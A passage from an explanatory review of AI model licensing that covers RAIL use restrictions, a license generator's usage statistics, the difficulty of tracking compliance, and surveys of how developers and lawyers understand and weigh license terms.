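The paper does give one example of a developer dropping restrictions for a practical reason. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a training dataset, under a license with use restrictions, then replaced that license with a standard open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, the switch made it possible to release the OLMo language models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

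### Which restrictions people select

The team had meanwhile built the kind of questionnaire the interviewees wanted, a license generator launched in March 2024. It puts ten use restrictions in every license and offers 15 optional ones. By mid-May 2025, people had created 308 licenses with it, not counting those with no name or with "test" in the name.

The most popular type of license allowed only research use. Many of these users evidently wanted to ban more than harmful uses, since a research-only license also excludes all harmless commercial uses.

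The most popular optional restriction was a ban on deliberately deceiving people, which appeared in 25% of the licenses, followed by bans on defamation or harassment (24%) and on breaking the law (23%). Bans on activities that risk death or injury were among the least popular, at 13% and 14%. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator leading to such harm. Optional bans on military surveillance and on building military or nuclear weapons were only slightly more common, at 16% and 17%, perhaps because the mandatory list already bans weaponry and warfare.

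The average license included fewer than three of the 15 optional restrictions, and only about half of the users customized the list. Whoever writes the default list therefore decides most of what these licenses forbid. Users couldn't remove the mandatory restrictions, so their choices don't show which of these they would have kept.

Creating a license also takes much less commitment than releasing a model under it. The paper gives nine examples of projects that used licenses from the generator, but doesn't report how many of the 308 licenses were applied to published work.

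### Why developers can't track compliance

Developers who put use restrictions in their licenses seldom find out whether anyone follows them. Existing tools for checking open-source licenses can detect RAIL-licensed code in a program, but McDuff and colleagues point out that these tools are much less able to detect how people use it. Someone could use the same chatbot to answer customers' questions or to harass a former partner without changing its code.

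A large company might have the staff to look for misuse, but an academic group usually doesn't. In future, fingerprinting could help by identifying a model even after someone has renamed or modified it, as could watermarking, which puts a hidden mark in the model's outputs. Somebody would still have to judge whether a particular use broke the license, and there is little infrastructure for that. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public place to report violations, modeled on an existing question-and-answer site for open-source software.

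They also expect that developers who can't monitor how their models are used may instead try to make them perform badly in certain areas. Moonshot took a similar approach when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

### How well developers understand license terms

Some people break licenses because they misunderstand them. *Do Software Developers Understand Open Source Licenses?* (Almeida, Murphy and Wilson, 2017) tested 375 people, mostly experienced programmers, on 42 cases involving three software licenses with varying degrees of copyleft, and compared their answers with those of a lawyer who specialized in the field.

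In 26 of the 42 cases (62%), at least 70% of the respondents agreed with the lawyer. Agreement reached that level in every case that involved a single license, but respondents struggled when a case combined two. This suggests that people who merge models with different licenses face a harder problem than fine-tuners who keep the parent model's license.

In one scenario, which closely resembles relabeling a fine-tune, a programmer copies an open-source project and wants to give the copy a different license. The study lists the cases in which many respondents disagreed with the lawyer or were unsure. Three of them involve such a change, all to a stricter license. The study also included changes to a looser license, but none of these are on the list.

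If uploaders understand licenses as well as these programmers did, few of those who replaced Gemma's terms with the Apache license thought they were allowed to. But the respondents had volunteered for a survey about licensing, and 85% had chosen a license for a project before. A hobbyist uploading a first fine-tune may know much less, and someone whose software fills in the license label may not have thought about the license at all.

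A different lawyer might also have given different answers. *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (Wintersgill, Stalnaker et al., 2024) surveyed 30 lawyers and other compliance specialists in the United States and interviewed 16 of them. The interviewees raised several questions that US courts haven't settled, such as whether a program that only calls GPL-licensed code must also be licensed under the GPL. They also found it hard to say what counts as distributing software, especially when customers use it online.

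The study didn't measure how often lawyers disagree, and the interviewees had different impressions. One thought American open-source lawyers agreed about the vast majority of cases. Another, who favors strict enforcement, saw the disputes as a political struggle between companies and people who defend users' rights. With so few court rulings, many lawyers rely on the open-source community's customs and on answers published by the organizations that write the licenses. OpenRAIL and the company licenses are much newer than the GPL and have had less time to acquire such customs, so lawyers probably find them harder to interpret.

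Questions on the Hub suggest that ordinary users find model licenses confusing too. Wang and colleagues, who reported license conflicts to software developers, also read 171 discussions about licenses on model pages. In 21.1% of them, someone asked what the terms allowed, such as whether they permitted commercial use. The figure for software projects was 3.6%. Another 52.0% of the model discussions were about adding a missing license, and only one discussion was about a conflict between licenses.

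Half of the 171 discussions were still open when the researchers collected them. An unanswered question about commercial use may deter a cautious developer as much as an outright ban would. But the researchers found license discussions for only 6% of the 3,988 models in their data. People may have understood the other models' licenses, or not cared about them.

### How much a license matters when choosing a model

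For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) put questions about model licenses to 50 people who had published language models on Hugging Face and 95 who had used the site's models in software on GitHub. The table gives some of their answers.

| | Model publishers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the license critical when selecting a model | 48.8% | 34.7% |
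| Rated the model's size critical | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Named license violations among their three main worries | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Named performance below what the developer claimed | 32.0% | 42.1% |

Both groups consider a model's license nearly as important as its size, but few respondents worry much about violating a license. These answers can be consistent, because someone who picks an Apache-licensed model has little to worry about. The differences between the two groups are small enough to be due to chance.

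The survey also suggests why license restrictions tend not to be restored once an uploader drops them. Only about three in ten respondents in each group had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. If the parent's uploader has replaced Google's terms with an Apache label, the rest will probably trust the label. Legal compliance was a main reason for tracing, so the people most likely to discover the original terms are those who already care about them.

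Only about 6% of the people invited took part, and those interested in documentation and governance were probably more likely to reply. The researchers also recruited only people who had published a model or written code that used one. This excludes developers whose employers' lawyers ended their only AI project, though it can include those who rejected Llama and chose Qwen.

### Caution among companies

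The most detailed evidence of corporate caution concerns ordinary software. In the 2024 survey by Wintersgill and colleagues, 18 of the 30 specialists had seen an organization's development or release process stall because someone had used licensed software improperly. Eight of the 18 said the software needed re-engineering.

Many companies try to prevent this with lists that tell programmers which licenses they may use freely and which need a lawyer's approval. One lawyer explained that even a seemingly harmless new license "requires more vetting by the powers that be" because it is unknown. If companies treat models the same way, Google and Meta would have lost some users because the Gemma and Llama terms were unfamiliar, regardless of what those terms prohibit.

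*Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) reports that 11 licenses cover 90% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, so a company could cover most of those models by vetting 11 documents. The other licenses can be much harder to vet. Besides the licenses in a standard software index, the researchers found another 1,479 license names on Hugging Face. Only 249 of them came with any text, which leaves lawyers with no written terms to approve for the rest.

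Programmers develop similar habits. *Developers' Perspectives on Software Licensing* (Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 58 developers, nine of whom had worked on AI-intensive systems, and interviews with seven. One developer said of MIT and Apache licenses, "I'm good to go". The hardest task listed in the survey was checking that a product complied with all its licenses, which 38 of the 58 rated somewhat or extremely difficult. When they chose licenses for their own software, 30 considered legal issues and 24 considered company policy, but only 13 considered the ethics of how people might use or distribute it. The ethical worries that led McDuff's interviewees to RAIL licenses may therefore be unusual among developers.

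Three of the 58 said they might look for a substitute when a component's license caused trouble. One recalled a case where the only suitable library had an incompatible license, so the company wrote its own. The license kept the company from using that library but didn't stop its project.

Some companies are less careful. An enforcement advocate among the 2024 interviewees said that businesses calculate their odds of being caught, and admitted that those odds are low. A lawyer said that very small companies can't afford compliance work. A lawyer with clients in several countries found French and Japanese companies more cautious than American ones. A survey of large European firms could therefore make license terms look much more effective than a survey of American startups would.

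Even a complete record of rejected models wouldn't show how many derivatives were never made, since some companies will have fine-tuned a different model and others would have kept their work private anyway. To estimate that number, researchers would have to survey developers about the last model they rejected, what they used instead and whether they published the result.
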